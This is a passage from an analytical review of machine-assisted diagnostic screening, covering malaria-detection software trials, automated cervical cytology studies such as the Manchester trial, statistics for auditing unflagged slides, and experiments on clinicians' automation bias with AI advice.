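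Four of the six had fewer than 200 parasites per microlitre by microscopy, but the others had 1,080 and 12,760. At the highest count, a scan of 200,000 red cells should have included about 500 parasites, so chance can't explain the miss. Addae and colleagues suggest a faulty smear, unusual-looking parasites or an error by the algorithm. If the smear was good, a technician who glanced at a few fields would very likely have found parasites.

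The study also claims that miLab can detect as few as 9 parasites per microlitre, the lowest density the device reported. But by the study's formula, one parasite in 200,000 red cells corresponds to 25 per microlitre. At that true density, about 37 percent of scans would contain no parasite.

An earlier study shows more clearly how sensitivity depends on parasite density. In *A digital microscope for the diagnosis of Plasmodium falciparum and Plasmodium vivax*, Ewnetu, Badu and colleagues (2024) tested miLab on 659 patients in Ethiopia and 991 in Ghana. miLab detected 94.3 percent of *P. falciparum* infections with more than 200 parasites per microlitre, as measured by PCR, but only 83 percent of all those with more than 20. Its specificity for *P. falciparum* was 94.0 percent. In Ethiopia, it detected 97.0 percent of *P. vivax* infections above 200 per microlitre, while local microscopy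 detected 67.0 percent. The difference from the results in Spain may be due to fresher blood, heavier infections or a different version of the software.

In the Kumasi study, miLab made one species error, labelling a *P. falciparum* infection as *P. vivax*. Addae and colleagues note that nobody has yet identified *P. vivax* in blood films in Ghana, so a local technician would have had good reason to doubt the label.

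Wrong counts are harder to notice because a technician can confirm that the cells on the screen contain parasites without discovering that the count is wrong. On average, miLab reported about a quarter as many parasites as expert-adjudicated microscopy. At that ratio, a patient with 100,000 parasites per microlitre, the study's cutoff for severe infection, would appear to have about 27,000. Addae and colleagues think the difference is unlikely to affect treatment much, but they accepted errors of up to fourfold in either direction.

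### EasyScan GO and Octopi

EasyScan GO has had the broadest field test, but no technician reviewed its results. Das and colleagues ran it on 2,250 films from 11 countries in 2018 and 2019. Compared with expert microscopy, the software had a sensitivity of 91.1 percent and a specificity of 75.6 percent. Below 200 parasites per microlitre, its sensitivity was 57 percent.

Film quality strongly affected specificity, which was 85.1 percent at sites with better films and 51.5 percent at sites with poorer ones, where artefacts often pushed the count above the fixed threshold. Sensitivity was slightly higher at the sites with poorer films, but Das and colleagues warn that this was sometimes "for the wrong reason". Artefacts can make an infected film test positive even if the software has detected few of its parasites. A technician who rejected the artefacts might then miss the infection, as with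 the Belgian stool analyser.

Reviewing the images would probably have removed many of the false positives, since expert microscopists read the same poor films accurately. Das and colleagues instead suggest adjusting the threshold for each site, which could make the software miss more light infections, and rejecting films that the software rates as poor.

The software identified the correct species in 93 percent of the *P. falciparum* infections and 92 percent of the *P. vivax* infections it detected, if a "mixed" result counts as correct for either. If "mixed" counts as wrong, the figures are 86 and 82 percent. Only 23 percent of its parasite counts were within 25 percent of the expert's count.

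Results for this family of systems also varied by setting in earlier and later tests. *Automated microscopy for routine malaria diagnosis* (Torres, Bachman and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 trial in which a forerunner called Autoscope had a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 85 percent against PCR at one Peruvian clinic. *Performance of a fully‐automated system on a WHO malaria microscopy evaluation slide set* (Horning, Delahunt and colleagues, 2021) reports that EasyScan GO correctly classified 33 of 35 slides as positive or negative on a World Health Organization test set. In a later clinical study covered by Robohub, a fully automated system found 99 of 113 infections that people had found by microscope.

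Octopi is at an earlier stage. The preprint *Octopi 2.0* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version. Stanford University (2026) describes it as 100 times more efficient than common alternatives, which is not a measure of diagnostic accuracy. According to The Scientist, the team is still validating the microscope against standard microscopy in seven African countries. To measure the value of human correction as well, the team would need to record each result before and after a technician looked at the images.

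### What each error costs the patient

A false positive can lead to unnecessary malaria treatment while the real cause of the fever, such as a bacterial infection, goes untreated. If 200 of 1,000 patients with fever had malaria, the Sudanese software alone would wrongly report it in 267 of the other 800. Review would cut the false positives to 31 but raise the number of missed infections from 18 to about 20.

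A correct positive can still mislead a doctor because, as Martín-Ramírez and colleagues point out, some patients with very light infections have a fever from another cause. Missing such an infection may do less immediate harm than missing a heavy one, but a light infection can still get worse without treatment.

A missed *P. falciparum* infection can kill, so the heavy infections that the software missed in Ghana are more worrying than its low sensitivity to traces of parasite DNA. A technician could catch some of these heavy infections by quickly checking several fields from every negative film. If the smear is bad, the technician needs to make another film.

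A rapid test, which detects parasite proteins, could also serve as a check, because platelets and poor staining don't affect it. But many rapid tests can miss some *P. falciparum* parasites, which lack the gene for the protein those tests detect. In Ethiopia, miLab found 51 of 52 infections with these parasites above 20 parasites per microlitre. Using miLab and a rapid test together would therefore protect patients better than using either alone, provided that a negative result from one doesn't automatically overrule a positive result from the other.

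## Cervical smears: decades of machine-assisted screening

Laboratories began using computers to search cervical smears in the 1990s, about twenty years before ARUP used Techcyte's software on patients' stool. The task resembles parasite screening in that a reader searches thousands of cells for a few abnormal ones, and most slides have none. Unlike parasite screening, cervical screening has had a large randomised trial in which one person read slides with a machine's help and a colleague then read the same slides in full. The assisted readers found 8 percent fewer of the abnormalities that need treatment. In most of the missed cases that researchers later checked, the machine had shown the reader the abnormal cells.

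### Three ways to divide the work

PAPNET used a neural network to pick out suspicious cells and showed a gallery of enlarged images to a cytologist (a specialist in cells) for review. According to CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*, laboratories charged patients an extra $30 to $40 per smear, and the FDA approved PAPNET only for quality control. It therefore rescreened smears that a person had already read. If it left an abnormal cell out of the gallery, the patient was no worse off than without PAPNET. Parasite laboratories use a similar gallery, but their software searches first, so nobody may ever see an egg that it leaves out.

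AutoPap also began as a quality-control machine, but its successor, FocalPoint, does the first search. According to *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), it ranks slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells. It marks up to a quarter of them "no further review", which means a laboratory can report them as negative without anyone looking at them. For each remaining slide, a motorised microscope takes the reader to ten fields of view.

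Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System doesn't rank slides, so a person looks at every one. Its microscope takes the reader to 22 fields chosen by the system. With both systems, a reader who sees anything abnormal in the chosen fields must search the whole slide, which helps to establish how serious the abnormality is. If all the chosen fields look normal, the reader calls the slide negative without searching the rest.

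### The Manchester trial

Kitchener and colleagues tested both systems for the English screening programme on 72,837 smears that one Manchester laboratory received between 2006 and 2009. They randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading only and 48,271 to both manual and machine-assisted reading. In the second group, a screener read each slide with the machine's help and left no marks on it. Another screener then gave the whole slide a rapid review, which takes about 90 seconds. The slide then went back into the ordinary queue, where the next screener read it manually without knowing whether anyone had read it before.

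The worse of the two results decided the woman's care. Women with high-grade changes went for colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. Those with low-grade changes usually had a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, and went for colposcopy if it was positive. The trial counted cases of CIN2+ (precancerous changes of grade 2 or worse), which doctors treat. Pathologists diagnosed these from tissue without knowing how anyone had read the smear, so, unlike in Kenya, the readers' judgments did not influence the reference standard.

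| | Found by both | Manual only | Assisted only | Neither | Assisted sensitivity relative to manual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIN2+ | 577 | 83 | 31 | 16 | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.95) |
| Grade 3 or worse | 340 | 39 | 21 | 4 | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99) |

Manual reading found 660 cases of CIN2+ and assisted reading found 608. The report's summary gives the lower limit for CIN2+ as 0.85, but the counts support 0.89. The trial can't establish either method's absolute sensitivity because women with two normal readings generally had no colposcopy.

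With machine assistance, screeners could read 60 to 80 percent more slides a day, and specificity was slightly higher, at 97.3 percent compared with 96.8 percent for manual reading. Kitchener and colleagues estimated that manual reading required 250 extra colposcopies to find 47 more cases of CIN2+. They considered the extra colposcopies worthwhile and advised against introducing the machines.

The assisted readers may have been more reluctant to call doubtful cells abnormal, but that can't explain the whole gap. They did report fewer low-grade changes, and 54 of the 83 cases they missed were low-grade on the manual reading. However, the manual reading graded the other 29 as moderate or worse, while assisted readers found only 8 cases of that severity that manual readers had missed.

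### Abnormal cells that readers saw and passed over

The team re-examined the chosen fields for 61 of the 83 cases that assisted reading had missed. Abnormal cells were visible in 46 of these cases. Reviewers found none in the other 15, six of which were slides that FocalPoint had marked "no further review".

The split of 46 to 15 may overstate the readers' share of the errors. Every slide in the review came from a woman with confirmed disease, so the reviewers had reason to look harder than a screener who expects a normal slide. Mixing in slides from healthy women would have been fairer. Still, an earlier study by Halford and colleagues found much the same, with abnormal cells in the chosen fields in 31 of 37 misses.

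Kitchener and colleagues looked for explanations in 39 of the misread slides. Nine had very few cells in the fields, seven had the abnormal cells at the edge of a field, and six had dense, dark clumps that are hard to judge. They found no reason for another nine. A manual reader moves across the slide in overlapping fields, so a cell at the edge of one appears nearer the middle of the next. The motorised microscope jumps between separate fields, and the reader also loses the context that surrounding cells provide.

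Several screeners found the assisted work monotonous, which may have made them less vigilant. Inexperience with the machines is a less likely cause, because the two methods disagreed about as often in the third year as in the first. One screener suggested training that would show staff their mistakes as they worked. The trial's protocol prevented this, but an ordinary laboratory could do it.

The results also cast doubt on quick checks. The assisted result included the 90-second review and still fell short of manual reading. In the assisted arm, this review was the only human check on slides marked "no further review", and it caught none of the four cases of grade 3 or worse. Technologists in Bern also take a quick look at stool slides without flags.

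### Slides that the machine set aside

FocalPoint marked 4,569 of 20,882 slides (22 percent) "no further review". These included slides from 10 of the 321 women with CIN2+ (3.1 percent). Among routine samples alone, the figure was 2 of 222. Kitchener and colleagues called the feature very reliable and thought it could save staff time even without the rest of the system.

Two misses in 222 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3 percent. The team could not retrieve 2,522 slides from storage, and could not have detected disease that both readings missed. This is still far better evidence than parasite laboratories have published about their unflagged slides, because a person had read all of these slides in full.

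Software may not be able to set aside most slides safely. FocalPoint sorted the slides it didn't set aside into five groups by risk. If the laboratory had also left the two lowest-risk groups unread, it would have set aside 54 percent of its slides and missed 14 percent of the women with CIN2+. Parasite software often leaves around 90 percent of slides unflagged. Infections are rarer than abnormal smears, and an egg may be easier to recognise than a slightly abnormal cell, but a laboratory still needs its own evidence that the slides it sets aside are as safe to leave unread as FocalPoint's lowest group.

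### Studies that favour the machines

Hologic's own trial, described in the imager's manual (Hologic, 2021), gave a more favourable result. Four US laboratories read the same slides manually and then, 48 days later, with the imager. Sensitivity for atypical cells or worse was 82.0 percent with the imager and 75.6 percent without it, according to Innolitics' summary of the FDA's records, *THINPREP (R) IMAGING SYSTEM*.

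The trial relied on cytologists rather than tissue samples to decide which slides were truly abnormal. They re-examined every slide with an abnormal result but only 5 percent of the negative ones, so most disease that both readings missed remained undetected, as it does in discrepant analysis.

An Australian study, *Accuracy of reading liquid based cytology slides using the ThinPrep Imager* (Davey, d'Assuncao and colleagues, 2007), found 1.29 more cases of high-grade disease per 1,000 women with the imager than with manual reading of conventional smears. The slides may explain some of the difference, because ThinPrep slides are cleaner: the laboratory first suspends the cells in liquid and filters them. A smaller study by Roberts and colleagues, which Kitchener and colleagues summarise, separated the two effects. Readers missed 28 cases on conventional smears, 14 on ThinPrep slides with the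 imager and 9 on ThinPrep slides without it. The last two numbers are too close to support a firm conclusion, but they are consistent with the Manchester result.

The strongest counterevidence comes from a trial in six Scottish laboratories, reported in Palmer, Nicoll and colleagues (2012), *Prospective parallel randomized trial of the MultiCyte™ ThinPrep(®) imaging system*. According to Kitchener and colleagues, the trial randomly assigned about 110,000 samples to manual or assisted reading, and the Scottish team judged the imager safe and more efficient. Readers reported high-grade changes in 1.45 percent of samples with the imager and 1.38 percent without it.

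The published p-value for that difference is 0.512, which implies a 95 percent interval from about 9 percent fewer high-grade reports to 22 percent more. The Scottish result is therefore compatible with a loss as large as Manchester's. The trial also counted abnormal smears rather than confirmed disease.

According to a health technology assessment in INAHTA's international database, the ThinPrep imager in Manchester was not significantly worse at detecting grade 3 disease. Its relative sensitivity for routine samples was 0.97, but the interval ran from 0.91 to 1.03, so a 9 percent relative loss of sensitivity remains possible. Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024), in *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme*, treat assisted and manual reading as performing equally overall, while noting that results vary between studies.

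The Manchester study's advantage is that people read the same slides with and without machine assistance, and tissue samples were used to check which reading was right. Its main weakness is that the result depends on a few assisted readers in one laboratory. It is good evidence that assisted reading can detect fewer cases even when the machine shows the right cells, but much weaker evidence that an 8 percent loss is typical.

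### Digital cytology with AI

Hologic's newer system, Genius, replaces the motorised microscope with a scan of the slide and a gallery of cells that AI has selected. The FDA authorised it in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology* (2026) describes it as the only system of its kind with FDA clearance.

*Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (2026) reviews an independent validation with 890 smears. Reading took 37 to 77 seconds per slide, compared with three to five minutes on Hologic's microscope system. Sensitivity for atypical cells or worse was at least 98.2 percent, but the validation counted a result as correct if two of three pathologists agreed on it. If each pathologist independently caught 90 percent of abnormal slides, 97 percent of abnormal slides would be caught by at least two of the three. A laboratory where one person reads each gallery should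 therefore expect lower sensitivity. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) lists a sensitivity of 66.7 to 91.7 percent for Genius.

Other recent work compares Genius with the older imager. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025) did so at a pathology practice in Dallas, in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*. Two of them work for Hologic. Such a comparison can show whether Genius's gallery works better than the older imager's 22 fields, but not whether either matches a full manual read.

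In a Chinese trial reported in *Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* (2024), cytopathologists using an AI system had higher specificity than the AI alone, while sensitivity did not differ significantly. This is close to what one would expect if reviewers mostly remove false alarms.

In another Chinese study, *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, cytologists confirmed more than 99 percent of the results that AI had classed as normal among 0.7 million women. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because most smears are normal. About 93 percent of women screened in England in 2008–9 had normal results, so software that labelled randomly chosen smears there as normal would have been right about 93 percent of the time. The study's more informative finding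 is that AI-assisted reading was more sensitive for CIN2+ than manual reading.

Detection of rare abnormalities remains hard to test. In *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected 185 smears with atypical glandular cells, an uncommon but important finding. To get that many, they used a set of 485 smears, 59 percent of them abnormal. As in the Dutch parasite study, readers of such a set have far more reason to expect an abnormality than they do in daily work.

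Some programmes now test for HPV first and examine cells only from women who test positive. *Closing the Automation Gap* (2025) evaluates AI that reads a special stain used to help decide which of these women need colposcopy. The AI was as sensitive as manual reading and more specific. Its developers suggest that laboratories first use it for quality control, as they once used PAPNET, and only later let it read slides with less human help or none.

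### Rescreening and daily limits in the United States

US federal rules require laboratories to rescreen at least 10 percent of the cervical smears that their screeners call negative. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist (the US term for a screener) rescreens them before the laboratory reports the results. The sample must include both randomly chosen smears and smears from patients at higher risk of cervical cancer.

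The rules also limit each person to 100 slides in 24 hours. This is an upper limit, not a target, and the laboratory sets a lower limit for each screener based on performance. The limits are higher for assisted reading. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* gives 200 slides for the ThinPrep imager and 170 for FocalPoint, with at least eight hours to read them.

At these limits, a screener has 4.8 minutes for a manual slide and 2.4 minutes for one on the ThinPrep imager. English guidelines limited screeners to five hours at the microscope per day. At the speeds in Manchester's workload survey, a screener could read about 45 slides manually or 100 with a machine in that time, about half the US maximum in each case. Gill (2012) argued in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to federal advisers, that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that changing the numbers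 alone would not be enough. In New York, the Wadsworth Center (2026) has proposed a limit of 80 cervical slides a day.

The Manchester counts show that a 10 percent rescreen can do little for individual patients. Assisted reading classed about 44,800 slides as negative, and manual reading found 83 cases of CIN2+ that assisted reading had missed. If the laboratory had manually re-read only a random tenth of those negatives, it would have found about eight of the 83 cases. Adding high-risk patients to the sample should find more, because missed cases are more common among them.

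Rescreening is also a slow way to identify a careless reader. With the ThinPrep imager, one Manchester screener could read about 14,000 slides a year. At the trial's average rate, they would miss about 24 cases that a manual reader could find. A 10 percent rescreen would reveal two or three of these, or about five for a colleague who missed twice as many. Differences this small often arise by chance, so the laboratory might need several years to tell the two screeners apart.

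### How much a clean audit can prove

A parasite laboratory could audit its unflagged slides in the same way. Suppose it fully re-reads *n* randomly chosen slides, and a share *p* of all the unflagged slides contains a missed parasite. The chance of finding no miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that a clean audit leaves plausible. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so

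upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The table applies this to the earlier invented laboratory, which had 913 unflagged slides:

| Slides re-read, no miss found | Upper limit on the miss rate | Missed infections this allows per 913 slides |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 3.3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

In that example, 1.5 of the 913 slides are infected, so a 10 percent sample will usually contain no infected slides. But a sample could also contain none if the software had missed about 30 infections, more than the 28.5 it flagged. The laboratory therefore couldn't rule out that its software misses half of all infections.

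The laboratory can combine its audit results over time. After 20 batches of 1,000 patients, it would have re-read the roughly 1,800 slides needed to bring the upper limit down to the true rate. But by then it should expect to have found about three misses, and even one miss raises the upper limit from 3 ÷ *n* to 4.7 ÷ *n*. If an update changes the software, slides from the old version may be of little use for estimating the new version's miss rate.

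The formula also assumes that the person who re-reads a slide finds every parasite on it. If they find only 80 percent of them, the upper limit after a clean audit rises to 3 ÷ (0.8 × *n*). A clean audit might prove almost nothing if the re-reading is as quick as Manchester's rapid review.

A laboratory can find more misses by rechecking slides that scored just below the threshold. In Manchester, CIN2+ was more than twice as common in the lowest-risk group that FocalPoint sent for review as among the slides it set aside. The laboratory should analyse these slides separately, though, because their miss rate will overstate the rate among all unflagged slides.

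### Adding known positives to routine work

Randomly re-reading unflagged slides is inefficient, mainly because so few of them are infected. A laboratory can avoid this by seeding, or adding slides with known infections to the routine queue without telling the reviewers. Each seeded slide tests whether the software and the reviewer detect the infection, and nobody has to search dozens of uninfected slides.

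If the software's sensitivity fell from 95 to 80 percent, it would miss 6 of the 30 infections per 1,000 patients in the invented laboratory. A 10 percent re-read of the negatives would still find none of those six more than half the time. With 30 seeded positives, the laboratory would also expect six misses, but it would know about all of them. If it investigated whenever the software missed four or more seeded positives, it would notice the decline almost nine times in ten. At 95 percent sensitivity, the same rule would raise a false alarm about once in 16 audits.

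A known positive tests only the steps that follow its entry into the process. A preserved stool sample tests everything from slide preparation to the final report. A prepared slide tests the scanner, the software and the reviewer, while a stored scan tests only the software and the reviewer. To measure the reviewer separately, the laboratory can count how many of the seeds flagged by the software the reviewer dismissed. ARUP already gives its staff mixtures of positive and negative scans, but the staff know they are being tested. A covert seed needs a plausible patient record, and the laboratory has to remove the seed before anyone sends out a result.

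Poorly chosen seeds can make the results look too good. A heavily infected teaching specimen is an easy test, and the software may have trained on it, as ParaScout had in the Netherlands. Lightly infected specimens, or heavily infected ones diluted with uninfected stool, are more useful. Too many seeds could make reviewers expect more infections than they normally see, so a laboratory should spread them over several weeks.

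Seeding also can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to include. All the seeds come from infections that someone has already found, and a laboratory without *Schistosoma* specimens can't seed *Schistosoma*. Random full re-reads can find an unfamiliar parasite or an egg unlike any in the laboratory's collection, so they are still worth doing even though most will find nothing.

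## Experiments on whether reviewers notice when the machine is wrong

A laboratory that seeds its routine work with known positives can find out how often its reviewers dismiss a real parasite, but not whether the software's answer led them to do it. To measure the software's influence, researchers need reviewers to judge the same images with and without its answer. Several groups have done this with mammograms, other scans and tissue slides.

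Their readers could accept a false alarm or overlook something because the software had not marked it.

### Correct answers that readers changed

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists, residents and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the same people repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI, whose detections were highly accurate on only about half of the images.

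An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, readers switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the AI's estimate was wrong. In another 29, they switched from a wrong answer to a correct one with the AI's help. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, but it reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

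Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7 percent, which is 38 changed answers divided by 560. But the 560 include every image on which the AI was right. Suppose the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of 25 percent for five of the 20 images, and readers had judged 100 of those 140 cases correctly by themselves. They would then have given up 38 percent of their correct answers on those images. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI, since people's estimates vary from one day to the next and no group repeated the task without it.

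The countdown didn't make these changes more frequent (19 of 280 estimates in each condition), but it made the resulting estimates worse, with an average error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a further analysis of the same experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the reader's own first estimate did. More experienced readers relied less on the AI's figure.

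Deliberately wrong advice had a much larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists gave 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the findings are. They believed that the suggested categories came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

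| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares correct advice with wrong advice and has no baseline without advice, so the gap includes whatever the radiologists gained from correct suggestions. Choosing a wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer. Still, a fall to 20 percent is hard to explain unless many radiologists simply adopted the suggestion.

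### False alarms and unmarked disease

Inexperienced readers were also the most easily misled in a study of brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without commercial AI software. The software raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans. The three inexperienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spot in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

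Correct advice helped the same inexperienced readers, who found 69 percent of the aneurysms by themselves and all of them with AI. The study wasn't designed to test aneurysms that the software missed, but many of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they trusted that the software had been tuned for high sensitivity and worried little about misses.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, planted both kinds of error. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The invented AI results called four of the cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. These are the error rates for those 12 patients, from the five radiologists whose readings the team analysed:

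| AI result shown | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for a scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Shown, and kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Shown, but not kept | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Kept on file, with a box around the suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The figures for missed cancers are based on only 20 readings in each row, so a rise from about 3 to 33 percent is a difference of about six readings. The eight healthy patients were also unusually hard to judge, since radiologists sent half of them for a scan even without AI.

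Researchers at the University of Nottingham have since tested readers on a real product's mistakes, in a study published in July 2026 and reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers judged 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with AI. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent, apparently because the marks were missing. For the 14 healthy women with false alarms, their specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent, so the false alarms did no harm on average.

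The readers may instead have become more reluctant to call anything cancer in the second round, which would also have lowered their sensitivity and raised their specificity. Their results on the cancers that the AI marked would help to settle this. An older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues summarise, can't have had this problem because it used separate groups of readers. When the software missed a cancer, 21 percent of readings made with its help were correct, compared with 46 percent of those made without it.

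People may overlook unmarked disease because they look elsewhere. In a 2025 eye-tracking study, radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it had marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. They also detected cancer more accurately, as RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports, so narrower attention isn't harmful when the marks are good. The Nottingham team also tracked eye movements but found only tiny differences, with fixations lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie reports this difference for the cancers that the AI missed, but the team's conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports it for the false alarms.

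Radiologists can find much of what software misses if they can see the whole scan. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI alone with radiologists who could see its results, on scans of patients with suspected bleeding in the brain. The AI missed 45 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists missed 12 and raised four. The radiologists therefore found at least 33 bleeds that the AI had missed, none of which a reviewer would have found if shown only a gallery of flagged objects.

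### Pathologists who overruled a correct AI

In two recent trials in pathology, readers wrongly rejected the AI's answer about as often as they wrongly followed it, or more often. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists examine 115 slides from the larynx twice, with and without AI. The AI missed the cancer on six of 39 cancerous slides. Pathologists missed it in 19 of the 48 assisted readings of those six slides, but the same pathologist had found it without AI in only five of those 19 cases. In another 15 readings, the AI correctly called the slide cancer and the pathologist chose a less serious diagnosis.

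Overall, the AI helped. By the published sensitivities, the eight pathologists missed cancer about 54 times without it and 35 times with it.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with a more accurate AI. Four senior and four junior pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without the AI, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2 percent without it and 91.7 percent with it. The AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those 120, but had been right without the AI in only 12 of the 93.

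Without AI, the pathologists also misdiagnosed most of the cases the AI got wrong, so the 12 correct diagnoses they gave up came from a small total. At most 27 of the 120 readings ended with the right diagnosis, so the pathologists had been right without AI in at most 39 (the 27 plus the 12). They therefore abandoned at least 31 percent of their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

These pathologists made far more errors by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Their error rate of 8.3 percent with AI corresponds to about 437 wrong diagnoses, of which at most 120 can have occurred where the AI was wrong. In at least 317 readings, then, a pathologist overruled the AI when it was right, which is about 6 percent of the readings in which it was right. The 15 rejected cancers in the larynx study are a similar share (15 of 264).

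### Why people miss rare targets

Disease was far more common in most of these experiments than in readers' ordinary work, so the results probably overstate how well readers perform. People miss a target more often when it is rare, even if it is no harder to see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Wolfe and colleagues showed that volunteers searching images for a target missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

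Some of these misses may be slips, in which a person who has pressed "absent" fifty times in a row presses it again before noticing the target. People also give up searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report anything. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses this change in the standard of evidence, known as a criterion shift. Someone who demands more evidence misses more targets but also raises fewer false alarms.

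Trained readers also miss more of what they're looking for when it is rare. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* compared mammogram readers in a laboratory test, where half of the cases had cancer, with readers in apparently ordinary practice, where 1 percent did. The readers in practice missed cancers that readers in the laboratory found. Lack of effort is unlikely to be the reason, since they thought the patients were real. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* also cites studies in which doctors found a smaller share of wrist fractures and of blood clots in the lung when these were rarer.

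A technologist who reviews small images doesn't have to search a whole slide, so giving up early should matter less. The criterion shift still applies, because after seeing a few hundred pollen grains, the technologist may mistake a blurred egg for another one.

### How screening changes the mix

When software sets most slides aside, infections are more common among the slides that a person reviews, by an amount that depends on the threshold. The table uses the earlier invented laboratory, with 30 infected slides in 1,000, and assumes that each reviewed slide shows five pieces of debris and each infected one also shows four real eggs. The last row is for software that flags all infected slides and 94 percent of uninfected ones, the share in Barcelona.

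| Software setting | Slides to review | Infected share of slides | Real share of flagged objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 87 | 33% | 21% |
| Lower threshold | 223 | 13% | 10% |
| Flags nearly everything | 942 | 3% | 2.5% |

At the high threshold, about one in five objects the reviewer sees is a real egg, so the low-prevalence effect should be weak. When the software flags nearly everything, real eggs are about as rare among the flagged objects as infected slides were before. A laboratory that lowers its threshold to catch more infections may therefore miss some of them at review, because its staff reject a larger share of real eggs. The earlier calculation for a lower threshold does not include this possible loss, because it holds reviewers' accuracy constant.

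Infections are rarer, by contrast, among the slides that the software does not flag. In the example, only 1.5 of the 913 unflagged slides are infected, or 0.16 percent. Technologists in Bern and at ARUP therefore take their quick look at such slides under the conditions in which people are most likely to miss something.

Averages across species also obscure the rare ones. The Belgian analyser falsely reported *Strongyloides*, a dangerous worm, in 8 percent of samples. If one patient in 1,000 had the worm, a reviewer would see about 80 samples with false larvae for each one with real larvae. Only about 1 percent of the samples flagged for *Strongyloides* would then contain it, even if the gallery had many *Blastocystis*.

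*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that AI sorting may shift readers' thresholds without their noticing, since it changes how common cancer is on their lists. This could help them find more cancers, but *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* calculates that the gain may not make up for the cancers AI removes from the lists. In one of its scenarios, AI set aside 141 breast cancers that radiologists had found in ordinary practice and kept 66 that they had missed. Even if radiologists found 70 percent of those 66 on their shorter list, the programme would find 95 fewer cancers overall.

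### Judging the image before seeing the answer

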